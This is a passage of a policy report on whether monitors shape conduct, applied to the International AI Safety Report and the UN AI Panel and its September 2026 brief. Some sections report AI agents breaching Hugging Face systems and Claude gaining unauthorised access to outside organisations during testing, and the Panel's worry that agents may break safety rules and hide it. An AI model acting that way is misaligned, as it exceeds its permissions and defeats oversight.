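The logarithm means each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before. The ministry does best by spending a share $(a+r)/(2a+r)$ of its budget on primary schools. With no international score ($r=0$), it splits the budget equally between primary and secondary schools. With $r=1$, a ministry that listens closely to parents ($a=4$) spends 56% on primary schools and 44% on secondary, while one that listens less ($a=1$) spends 67% on primary and 33% on secondary.

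This result casts doubt on some apparent successes. The autocracies in Hendrix and Wong's study and the governments with weak courts in Schmidt's may be unusually free to shift effort towards whatever outsiders can see. The gains can still be real. More children did go to primary school, and in a poor country that may well have been the right priority. But judging whether the whole policy succeeded also requires checking what happened in related policy areas.

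Monitors can reduce the problem by monitoring more things or by changing the target occasionally, though frequent changes would prevent a government from comparing its results with last year's. They can also vary what they say about the results. *For better or worse*, an analysis of UN treaty body reports, distinguishes criticism alone, praise alone, and a mixture of the two. Criticism that also gave credit for progress was associated with better protection of rights. A minister who has done half of what a committee asked can show such a report to his colleagues as a reason to finish. However, the committees probably find more to praise in countries that are already improving, and that alone could produce the association.

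### How strong the evidence is for each condition

Much of the best evidence concerns promises and laws, the two lower levels of effect. The studies that measure conduct or harm to people mostly compare countries, which brings a selection problem. The bribery study is an exception. The strength ratings are judgements about each study's design and apply only to the level of effect in the last column.

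| Condition | Main evidence | Strength | Level of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic is a friend of the government | 41,066 UPR recommendations (Terman and Voeten) | Fairly strong, though friends may ask for easier things | Reply or promise |
| The critic has power over the government | Text of US and Amnesty reports (Zhou and colleagues) | Weak to moderate, and climate negotiators disagree | Conduct and harm to people |
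| The government faces little open criticism at home | Press reports and Amnesty appeals (Hendrix and Wong) | Moderate, and disputed | Conduct and harm to people |
| Institutions are strong and the public cares | Opinions of climate negotiators (KPBS) | Weak, because nobody measured conduct | Expected change in policy |
| Banks are likely to act on the finding | FATF listings (Morse; Lagarda and Verastegui) | Fairly strong for laws, but the size of the financial harm is disputed | Law or policy |
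| Lenders cut aid after a condemnation | Votes in the UN Commission (Lebovic and Voeten) | Moderate for aid | None shown |
| Home governments can punish the companies involved | List experiment in Vietnam (Jensen and Malesky) | Fairly strong, but from one country | Conduct, by companies |
| The target covers what people actually need | School enrolment in 114 countries (Bisbee and colleagues) | Moderate to strong that narrow targets divert effort | Conduct, through public services |
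| The report gives credit as well as blame | Treaty body reports (*For better or worse*) | Weak to moderate | Conduct and harm to people |

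## What the two AI panels are and what they have done

The two international panels on AI have published fewer than a dozen documents between them, so anyone judging their effect has to look at individual documents and decisions. Researchers who study the Universal Periodic Review, by contrast, can count tens of thousands of recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs one of the AI panels and co-chairs the other.

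### The International AI Safety Report

At the AI safety summit the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to back a shared assessment of the science, and Bengio took charge of it. An interim version, the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out the following May. Its secretariat was inside Britain's AI Safety Institute. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before another summit. The field was moving too fast for a yearly report, so the writers also published two short updates in 2025, one on new capabilities in October and one on managing risks in November.

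The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of tasks. It describes their abilities, the harm they might cause and how well known safeguards work, but it doesn't recommend particular policies.

About 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers who comment on drafts, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face have also reviewed drafts. The writers decide what goes in, and no government has to approve the text, whereas governments must approve the climate panel's summary. As a result, no government has committed itself to the findings.

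It also lets the writers record a disagreement without settling it. e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, a copy of a Guardian article, quotes the 2025 edition on loss of control, the fear that an AI system could escape human direction. Some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity.

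### The UN AI Panel

The UN's panel grew out of concern about the countries missing from international discussions on governing AI. By the UN's count, 118 had taken no part in any influential process. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), an advisory body set up by Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue in September 2024. Member states promised both that month, and the General Assembly created them in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025.

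Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the Panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that his side wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. He says richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence, and nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance.

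The richer countries got most of what they wanted. According to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised to take no instructions from any government or other source. The Panel works by "broad consensus", so no member has to endorse every point. It must summarise existing research in a way that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it does not cover military AI.

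| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
| Subject | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Experts | About 100 under one chair, plus advisers whom governments nominate | 40 whom the General Assembly appoints for three years, with two elected co-chairs |
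| How they agree | The writers control the text, and the chair takes final responsibility | Broad consensus among the members |
| Secretariat | British government | UN |
| Products | Full editions, with short updates | Yearly report, with thematic briefs |
| Main audience | Governments at the AI summits | All 193 UN members, at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

### The American objection

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2 (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). Guterres had proposed them after UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Another 72 members did not vote, so the margin overstates how many governments actively wanted the Panel.

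The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should not dictate how AI is governed and should concentrate on its core work, such as peace and human rights. She also objected to attempts to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition this century.

Guterres had argued that the Panel would let every country take part in the debate on an equal footing, whatever its technical capacity, but this answers a different worry from Lovelace's. The mandate is a more direct answer to Lovelace, because a panel that may not recommend a policy can hardly dictate one. Lovelace's concern still has some merit, because the Panel reports to a dialogue on how to govern AI, and a shared account of the risks could well make regulation easier to agree on, which is roughly what the Panel's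 supporters hope for.

Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel despite their government's vote. Two members are from China, including Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business.

### The preliminary report and the Geneva dialogue

The Panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write its preliminary report. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and published the report on 1 July.

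The Panel's central finding is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. It adds that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that can plan and act with little supervision) will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. Governments therefore face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, because they need evidence before making big decisions, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to act.

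Much of the report concerns who has the power to act on this. The United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China another 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Dozens of tools for governing AI are already in use, but few people measure whether they work, so the Panel faces the same gap in evidence as research on human rights monitoring.

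In the press release for the launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted Secretary-General Guterres urging leaders to act on the evidence "together, and without delay". Unlike the scientists, he could tell governments what to do.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which receives the reports of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, opened a two-day session in Geneva on 6 July. The forum gave the Panel an audience of governments, along with companies, academics and civil society, but it cannot adopt binding rules, so nothing said there obliges governments to act on the report. The Panel's next annual report will inform the next session, in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The 2025 resolution had already provided for the dialogue to alternate between the two cities, so the New York session is not a result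 of the Geneva talks.

### Is the Panel independent, and careful enough?

Oweke thinks the Panel's founders left too much unsettled. The resolution does not say how the Panel should set its rules of procedure and working methods, because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. In the climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member states decides matters such as conflict-of-interest policy and how reports are approved. Those panels also spend years on each report, so outside experts have time to check the drafts thoroughly. The UN AI Panel reports every year, which leaves less time for review, and its thematic briefs get even less scrutiny.

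A six-year cycle would be too slow to be useful for AI. A two-year-old climate report is still mostly right, but a two-year-old description of what AI agents can do is badly out of date. The plenary whose absence Oweke regrets also lets governments water down findings. (His negotiating bloc had wanted closer links with governments, so he is partly reopening an argument it lost.) But the need for speed doesn't excuse the lack of clear rules, which would have taken far less time to write than a climate report.

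His point about industry is harder to answer. Four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleges close ties between the Panel and donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, and reports that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest.

The Panel names its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Its members also promise to take no instructions, but that does not deal with conflicts of interest, since someone who owns shares in a company can favour it without being told to. However, excluding everyone from industry would deprive the Panel of expertise, because much of the knowledge about the most advanced systems is inside the companies that build them.

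Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the preliminary report's definition of AI and compares it with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also left the phrase out, but kept the idea that somebody designs the system to act with some autonomy. The Panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio fears that policies based on it will leave out the people responsible.

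The AI Act's definition, which Salvaggio uses for comparison, doesn't say who sets a system's objectives either, yet the Act places duties on the companies that develop the most powerful models. Lawmakers can assign responsibility outside the definition. The Panel also wrote, as Salvaggio acknowledges, that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm. His criticism is still fair as a comment on wording, and others tend to copy a UN body's wording.

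He also argues that warnings about extinction are free advertising for AI companies, because they make the product sound powerful. Combined with the complaint about industry ties, this means the Panel would look like it was helping the companies whether its report was reassuring or alarming.

### The September brief

On 21 September 2026 the Panel published its first thematic brief. It covered an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel had never before assessed a named incident at named companies, and doing so brought its work a little closer to that of a special rapporteur. However, the brief assessed the event and its causes, and did not judge any government.

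*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, relied on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by the research group METR and earlier studies. The Panel had no power to demand documents or interview staff. It was in much the same position as a human rights expert who cannot enter a country, except that the companies had chosen to publish a good deal.

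The immediate lesson of *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel worries more about how developers train agents, because training can give an agent its own goals, and the agent may then deliberately break safety rules and hide what it is doing. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to take the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

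In keeping with its mandate, the Panel described how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk and offered these methods as options. Readers could easily mistake the options for demands. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a copy of a story from the UN's own news service, presents them as a demand in its headline. Panel member Qinghua Lu had added to the confusion by saying in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

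The Panel published the brief as an advance unedited version in the week when world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. Readers in New York had it while they were discussing the subject, but the text was still open to correction. Cash and colleagues described this trade-off between salience and credibility, and Oweke had warned about it in June.

The members reacted differently to the evidence. Several warned against apocalyptic talk on the day the brief came out, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. One of them, Google DeepMind executive Joëlle Barral, responded to former employees of AI companies who had predicted human extinction by saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Chen (2026), in *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, reports that Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can reasonably infer,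 and said experts still disagree about the inferences.

### Who has used the panels' work

Both panels have reached senior officials. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute discussed the second edition of the International AI Safety Report with Bengio in February 2026. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board lists the first edition as a resource in a brief on AI deception, published by UNU. But Bengio has served on that board, so the citation is weak evidence that the report reached anyone new.

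The most prominent occasion came two days after the September brief, when France, then president of the UN Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio spoke alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. He told ambassadors that the companies were racing by choice, and he called for governments to license the most advanced AI. The Panel could not have made that recommendation itself, but some ambassadors may not have cared much whether Bengio, its co-chair, was speaking for the Panel or for himself.

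There is little reason to credit the brief with the meeting. Governments rarely arrange within two days a Security Council session that includes three chief executives, and the summer's incidents were reason enough to hold one. The Panel may have affected who was invited, since Bengio spoke as its co-chair, but he was already one of the best-known scientists in the field.

All of this is at the lowest of the four levels of effect. The next level is laws, and a panel's influence on them is hard to trace because both panels summarise research that anybody can read. A legislator who has read the original studies may write the same clause as one who has read only the summary. Dates can rule out a panel's influence on some laws. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, before either panel had published a full report, so the Act's main duties cannot be attributed to either panel.

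A distinctive phrase can help trace a panel's influence. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report used the term "evidence dilemma", and the UN AI Panel used it again in July 2026. This shows ideas passing from one panel to the other, which is unsurprising because they share a chair. If the phrase appeared in the preamble to a law, it would be better evidence of the panels' influence than a general reference to AI risk.

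Asked in February what had changed since the report's 2025 edition, Bengio picked out agents that work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another under less human oversight. Agents of that kind began causing trouble at OpenAI in May, and that timing is discouraging for the report's effect on conduct. The company had reviewers among the report's readers, so a lack of information probably does not explain the failure. One failure does not show that the report was useless, because nobody can count the incidents it may have prevented at other companies. Nobody yet knows whether either panel has reduced harm to people.

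### Did the brief matter to the European Commission?

The European Commission's inquiries are the best test of the brief's influence, because the Commission has real powers and questioned the companies soon after the brief appeared.

The incidents became public over the summer. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and Anthropic reported that its Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 2 August the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable models. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and in October sent formal requests for information. This account comes from *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws partly on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

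The brief came out on 21 September. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described the requests in a speech 18 days later, on 9 October. The timing doesn't show whether the brief prompted them. The Commission would very probably have made them anyway, because it had new powers and was dealing with two serious incidents and unsatisfactory documents.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how little the timing can tell us. Let $I$ mean that the brief influenced the requests, and let $E$ be a piece of evidence:

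$$\frac{P(I\mid E)}{P(\text{not }I\mid E)}=\frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not }I)}\times\frac{P(E\mid I)}{P(E\mid \text{not }I)}$$

The last fraction determines how much the evidence changes our estimate. Evidence is informative only if it would be much more likely when the brief mattered than when it didn't. Suppose we initially give the brief a 20% chance of having mattered. This figure and the others here are invented.

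| Evidence, taken on its own | Chance of seeing it if the brief mattered | Chance if it did not | New probability that it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requests came after the brief | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| A Commission document cites the brief | 30% | 10% | 43% |
| An internal note shows officials adding a question because of it | 10% | 0.5% | 83% |

A citation is limited evidence of influence because officials often cite an authority to support a decision they have already made. An internal note would be far better evidence. EU law lets anyone request the Commission's documents, but the Commission can refuse while an investigation is under way, so a researcher may wait years to see such a note.

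The content of the requests could also show whether the brief influenced them. Virkkunen said they covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. These topics overlap with the brief, but any regulator would ask about them under a law that requires companies to assess and reduce risk. A question about how training gives agents goals of their own would be stronger evidence of influence, because the Panel put unusual weight on that.

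A rough comparison within the case also counts against the idea that the brief triggered the Commission's requests. The brief was about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, so if it had been the trigger, one would expect the Commission to treat OpenAI differently from Anthropic, whose incident was not the brief's subject. The Commission sent requests to both, and Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The comparison is not decisive, since the Panel also discussed the risks of agents in general.

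Other authorities acted without it. In the incident database behind the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an entry dated 23 August, four weeks before the brief, mentions an official investigation by the state of Alabama. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so it is more a lead than proof. The Commission also has its own advisers, including a scientific panel that the AI Act created and that can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Virkkunen gave her speech of 9 October to that panel. If any group of scientists influenced the requests, it is more likely to have been this one.

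The brief could still matter in a legal dispute over the AI Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents, which happened during testing, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. When Bengio presented the brief, his main point was that the danger had appeared "in a real system, not a laboratory". That statement would help a Commission lawyer argue that the testing had gone beyond research, particularly because the General Assembly appointed the panel's members with European support.

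By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Proceedings could begin that month or in January, and a company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Commission would have to give written reasons for a fine, and these would provide the first good opportunity to see whether its officials had used the Panel's work.

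## Whether the findings carry over to AI panels

Failing to influence the United States would limit an AI panel more than it limits a human rights body, which can still help people in the other 192 countries. The United States holds about three quarters of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, so the panel would have no influence over most of the industry it assesses. The United States sent no substantive replies to the UN's human rights experts in 2025, and in 2026 it voted against the UN AI Panel and skipped its own Universal Periodic Review (UPR).

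This is one of several differences between AI and human rights. Some make a panel less likely to have influence, and others could help it.

### What is different about AI

A UN expert who writes to a government about torture can usually cite a treaty that the government has ratified. No worldwide treaty sets how strictly governments must supervise AI companies, so a minister can answer criticism by saying the country has broken no rule. That makes shaming less likely to work. The American trafficking grades worked partly because officials could find out exactly what the rater wanted.

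However, the lack of a standard should help a panel that informs governments. Haas expected experts to have the most influence while governments are still unsure what they want. People who measure an industry can also supply the missing standard. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the first edition of their index, which scores how much AI companies disclose, contributed to the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act.

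Another difference is that the police work for the government that a UN expert criticises, whereas AI researchers mostly work for companies, so a panel has to persuade a government, which then has to persuade or force a company. If half of governments acted on a finding, and half of the companies they dealt with then changed their conduct, the finding would change company conduct in a quarter of cases. Jensen and Malesky's bribery study suggests that governments can influence companies where the law already provides penalties.

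But customers can put pressure on companies directly. In the 2025 index, the four companies that sell AI mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and the public. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business takes on some of the risk of any model it builds into its own product, so it asks the seller more questions. Those buyers could use a panel's findings to ask better questions.

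The concentration of AI in a few countries is a more serious obstacle. If a panel improved policy everywhere except the United States and China, the improved policies would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Most human rights studies estimate an average effect across many states, which is weak evidence of how two powerful rivals will behave. Terman's work suggests that each would dismiss criticism from the other. But there are also few leading companies, and most want to sell in Europe, so a single regulator with a large market can reach many of them.

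AI companies can also hide more than states can. Relatives of torture victims can write to monitoring bodies in Geneva, but a company that runs a dangerous test on its own computers may leave no outsider who knows about it. Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had assessed their model's risks before release and published the results at release. Secrecy makes a panel less likely to have influence, because it can't publicise what it doesn't know about. A panel has a better chance when an incident affects outsiders, as the breach at Hugging Face did, because the injured company has its own reasons to talk.

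The last difference is speed. The UN AI Panel's preliminary report put the doubling time for the complexity of tasks that AI can handle at four to seven months, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). With a doubling time of $d$ months, the growth over a year is

$$2^{12/d}$$

which gives a factor of 3.3 for seven months and 8 for four. Officials who read last year's report are reading about much weaker systems, and that gives them an easy excuse to ignore its details. They may also need outside advice more than ever, because few ministries can keep up on their own. Speed therefore probably reduces the influence of a yearly report but makes short, frequent updates more useful.

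Overall, these differences are a bigger problem for a panel that tries to shame governments than for one that informs them or supplies evidence to a regulator.

### What scores have done to AI companies

Researchers have publicly graded AI companies since 2023, so there is some direct evidence on how companies respond to monitors who cannot punish them.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined the following year. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangers and to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House set up no way to check whether they did. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments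 to the White House?*, 2025).

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security could score zero by not disclosing it. Some companies also build few models of their own and have little to protect. The scores don't show whether the commitments changed anything. Companies that signed early tended to score higher, but they may have already cared more about safety.

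The transparency index is better evidence because it has followed companies over time. Each edition asks 100 questions about what companies disclose.

| Edition | Average score | Top score | How the researchers got their information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 | They searched public sources on 10 companies |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 | 14 companies sent in reports, with the same questions as before |
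| 2025 | 41 | 95 | 7 of 13 companies sent in reports, with many new questions |

Scoring clearly drew out information in 2024. Companies published something new on an average of 16.6 questions, which explains much of the rise in scores. Some of this information was valuable, such as how much computing power went into training a model, while some was easy for companies to disclose, such as a statement that they had used no human labour to create training data.

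The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the questions had changed and the researchers had added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. But Meta's score dropped by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and some companies stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still ranked third. Anthropic and Mistral took part in 2024 but sent no report in 2025, so the researchers had to gather the information themselves.

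The index may have had more lasting success on the protection of model weights. Eight of the 13 companies now describe their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index, though a description doesn't prove that the measures work. The result also can't be treated as a simple before-and-after comparison with the White House study, because only six companies appear in both.

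The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports experts' grades of the leading AI companies' safety practices. The institute is not a neutral observer, since it is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. In the July 2026 edition, six of the nine companies failed on "existential safety", and the best grade was D+. No company failed on information sharing, where the best grade was B+. Companies seem much more willing to tell outsiders about their work than to prepare for the most extreme risks.

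Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the index's finding that the largest companies weakened important commitments while their models grew more powerful. However, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed it among the stragglers. A bad grade may have prompted Meta to improve, but xAI's fall from fourth to seventh would by itself have moved Meta up one place.

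As with UPR Info's count of recommendations, nobody knows what the companies would have done if no one had scored them. The evidence suggests that monitors can get companies to disclose information fairly easily but have trouble getting them to keep doing it. There is no good evidence yet that scoring has made any company's conduct safer.

### Silence and reprisals

AI companies could react to monitoring by disclosing less. The UN AI Panel wrote its September brief largely from what OpenAI and Hugging Face had chosen to publish. If every company that admits to an incident becomes the subject of a UN brief, the next company to have one may choose not to disclose it.

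Suppose a company has had an incident that no outsider knows about. It will disclose the incident if

$$D < qH$$

where $D$ is the cost of disclosure, $q$ is the chance that the story comes out anyway, and $H$ is the cost of being caught hiding it. Say that $H$ is 50 and $q$ is 0.3, so that hiding has an expected cost of 15. If disclosure costs 10, the company discloses. If the prospect of a critical brief raises the cost of disclosure to 20, it keeps quiet. A monitor counting published incidents would then see fewer of them and might conclude that AI had become safer.

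The chance $q$ that the story comes out anyway depends heavily on employees. If good legal protection for whistleblowers raised $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5, hiding would have an expected cost of 25, and the company would disclose again. But the company can also lower $q$ by making employees afraid to talk. Steinert and Smidt attribute the same reasoning to governments that punish human rights groups for writing to the UN.

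A company would use different methods, such as dismissing an engineer, suing her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, or quietly giving her no more interesting work. Leaving her name out of a report may not protect her if only a dozen people had access to the test logs it describes. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Oweke notes that some large American technology companies have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. Some members of the UN AI Panel work for such companies, which could therefore put pressure on the experts as well as their sources.

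A legal duty to report serious incidents would address part of the problem by giving companies more reason not to hide them. Without such a duty, a panel should be suspicious of a fall in reported incidents until it knows whether employees feel safe to speak up. The transparency index already covers whether companies disclose security incidents and have a policy to protect whistleblowers, so researchers could track both over time.

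### How the two panels measure up

The table compares both panels against the conditions under which monitoring seems to have worked elsewhere. It also includes a condition from the history of the ozone treaty, a scheduled process for using the panels' advice.

| Condition | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| The critic is a friend of the government | Unmet: it criticises no government | Unmet: it criticises no government, and the United States opposed its creation |
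| The critic has power over the government | Unmet: it can only publish | Unmet: it can only publish |
| The finding tells the government something new | Partly met: useful to states with few experts, less so to the United States and China | Partly met, for the same reason |
| Institutions are strong and the public cares | Partly met: courts and newspapers can press the US government but not China's | Partly met, for the same reason |
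| Banks, lenders or customers act on the finding | Unmet: none of them has to consult it | Unmet: none of them has to consult it |
| Governments can punish the companies involved | Partly met: the EU can fine them, but many states have no such law | Partly met, for the same reason |
| No narrow target diverts effort | Met: it covers many risks and gives no scores | Met: it covers benefits as well as risks and gives no scores |
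| The report gives credit as well as blame | Unmet: governments get neither | Unmet: governments get neither |
| A regular process takes up the findings | Partly met: editions come out before AI summits, which set no shared limits | Partly met: the yearly Global Dialogue receives its report but cannot adopt binding rules |

Counting the "unmet" entries would make the panels look worse than they are, because several of the conditions concern criticism of governments, which neither panel is trying to provide. The unmet conditions about customers, penalties and a regular process are more worrying, because even a panel that only informs needs somebody to use the information.

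The conclusions for the two panels are almost the same, despite their different designs. The UN AI Panel's broader membership may make governments in developing countries more willing to trust it, but does little to involve the customers and regulators who could act on the panel's findings.

### Option 1: assess the science and name no state

The simplest design is to leave the AI panels roughly as they are. The best support for this comes from the ozone treaty, which governments tightened with help from expert panels that did not judge any country's plans.

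Supporters can also argue that a panel would lose its scientific standing if it judged states. Oweke warns that too much government involvement makes the science less credible, while complete isolation makes it irrelevant. He does not discuss grading states, but his account suggests why it would be dangerous. He points out that governments have found it increasingly hard to approve the climate panel's reports as climate change has become more politicised, even though the panel assesses no individual country. An AI panel that declared American or Chinese policy inadequate would probably face the same trouble sooner. Its own members, who come from both countries and work by broad consensus, would also have to agree to the verdict.

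The UN's treaty bodies are a partial counterexample. They regularly judge states, and the diplomats and experts Carraro surveyed still thought the treaty bodies gave a more accurate picture than the UPR. But a treaty body applies rules that the state has accepted. An AI panel would have to write the rules it applied, and a government could reasonably ask who gave it the authority to do so. The argument about scientific standing is therefore convincing for now, but it would weaken if governments agreed on a standard.

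The drawback of this option is that no government has to respond. A report that stresses uncertainty may also encourage each government to leave prevention to the others, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold game. People who want to hold somebody responsible will object, as Salvaggio has. Staying neutral has not satisfied the United States either.

### Option 2: publish incident briefs with replies

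The UN AI Panel tried half of this option with its September brief. The other half would be to send a draft to the company and its home government, ask each what it has changed, and publish their replies after a fixed period. The UN's human rights experts handle their letters in a similar way.

The panel can check a published reply later. If OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it trains agents, the panel could ask for evidence in a second brief. Schoner's study of rulings on individual petitions also suggests that a finding about one case can influence conduct, at least for a while and when campaigners publicise it. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity all learned to manage danger partly through incident reporting.

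The main drawback is that companies may stay silent about incidents, since those that disclose the most would receive the most briefs. The panel could reduce this risk by also covering incidents that companies failed to disclose and by giving credit to companies that reported theirs early. Oweke points out that briefs also go through less scientific checking than the yearly report. A chance to correct errors before publication would help, but waiting two months for replies would make the brief less timely, so the panel could publish a short factual notice first.

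Company lawyers would probably object, because a candid reply could later become evidence in court. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), from the incident-tracking site Bot Mutiny, mentions a Hugging Face lawsuit. The US government would very likely object too. Given how the government treats letters from human rights experts, a panel that asked what it had done about an incident should expect no answer, but the lack of a reply would at least be public.

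### Option 3: have governments review one another's AI policies

Governments could examine each other's AI policies on a schedule, as they do with human rights at the UPR. Schmidt's lottery study supports this idea, since it found some changes in official conduct and no general backlash. The OECD's peer reviews on bribery seem to have influenced companies as well.

The UN AI Panel could write a short background paper on the science for each review and leave the criticism to governments. The panel would then not have to judge anyone, which would largely avoid the threat to its scientific standing, though the country under review might still dispute the paper.

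The UPR's timetable would be much too slow for AI. It reviews each country about every 54 months, and if the doubling times in the preliminary report held for that long, AI would be handling tasks between 200 and 12,000 times as complex by the next review. That is too long to trust a trend, but a review could easily end up checking promises about systems that no longer matter. Reviewing every UN member every year or two would take an enormous amount of work, so it would make more sense to review perhaps 20 countries with large AI companies or data centres every two years.

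Governments might take steps that look good in a review, such as publishing a national AI strategy, without changing what their companies do. The UPR's recommendations are often mild, and recommendations on AI policy would probably be milder still because reviewers would have no treaty to cite. Large AI powers would object to the scrutiny. Smaller countries might object to being left out of a review of 20 countries, since many of them supported the UN AI Panel in order to get a say, though they could still act as reviewers.

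### Option 4: pass findings to a body with powers

The EU's scientific panel on AI sends its warnings to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission lists Bengio among the panel's members, who chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as their chair.

The panel's formal warnings are known in law as qualified alerts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains what an alert can lead to.

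1. Members suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it is powerful enough to fall under the law's stricter rules. The law presumes that a model is powerful enough if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.
2. A majority of the panel, or at least 31 of its 60 members, votes to send an alert with reasons.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide what to do. It can start the process of demanding documents, testing the model or requiring safety measures, or it can close the alert.
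4. If the AI Office acts, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. The AI Office may refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary or disproportionate.

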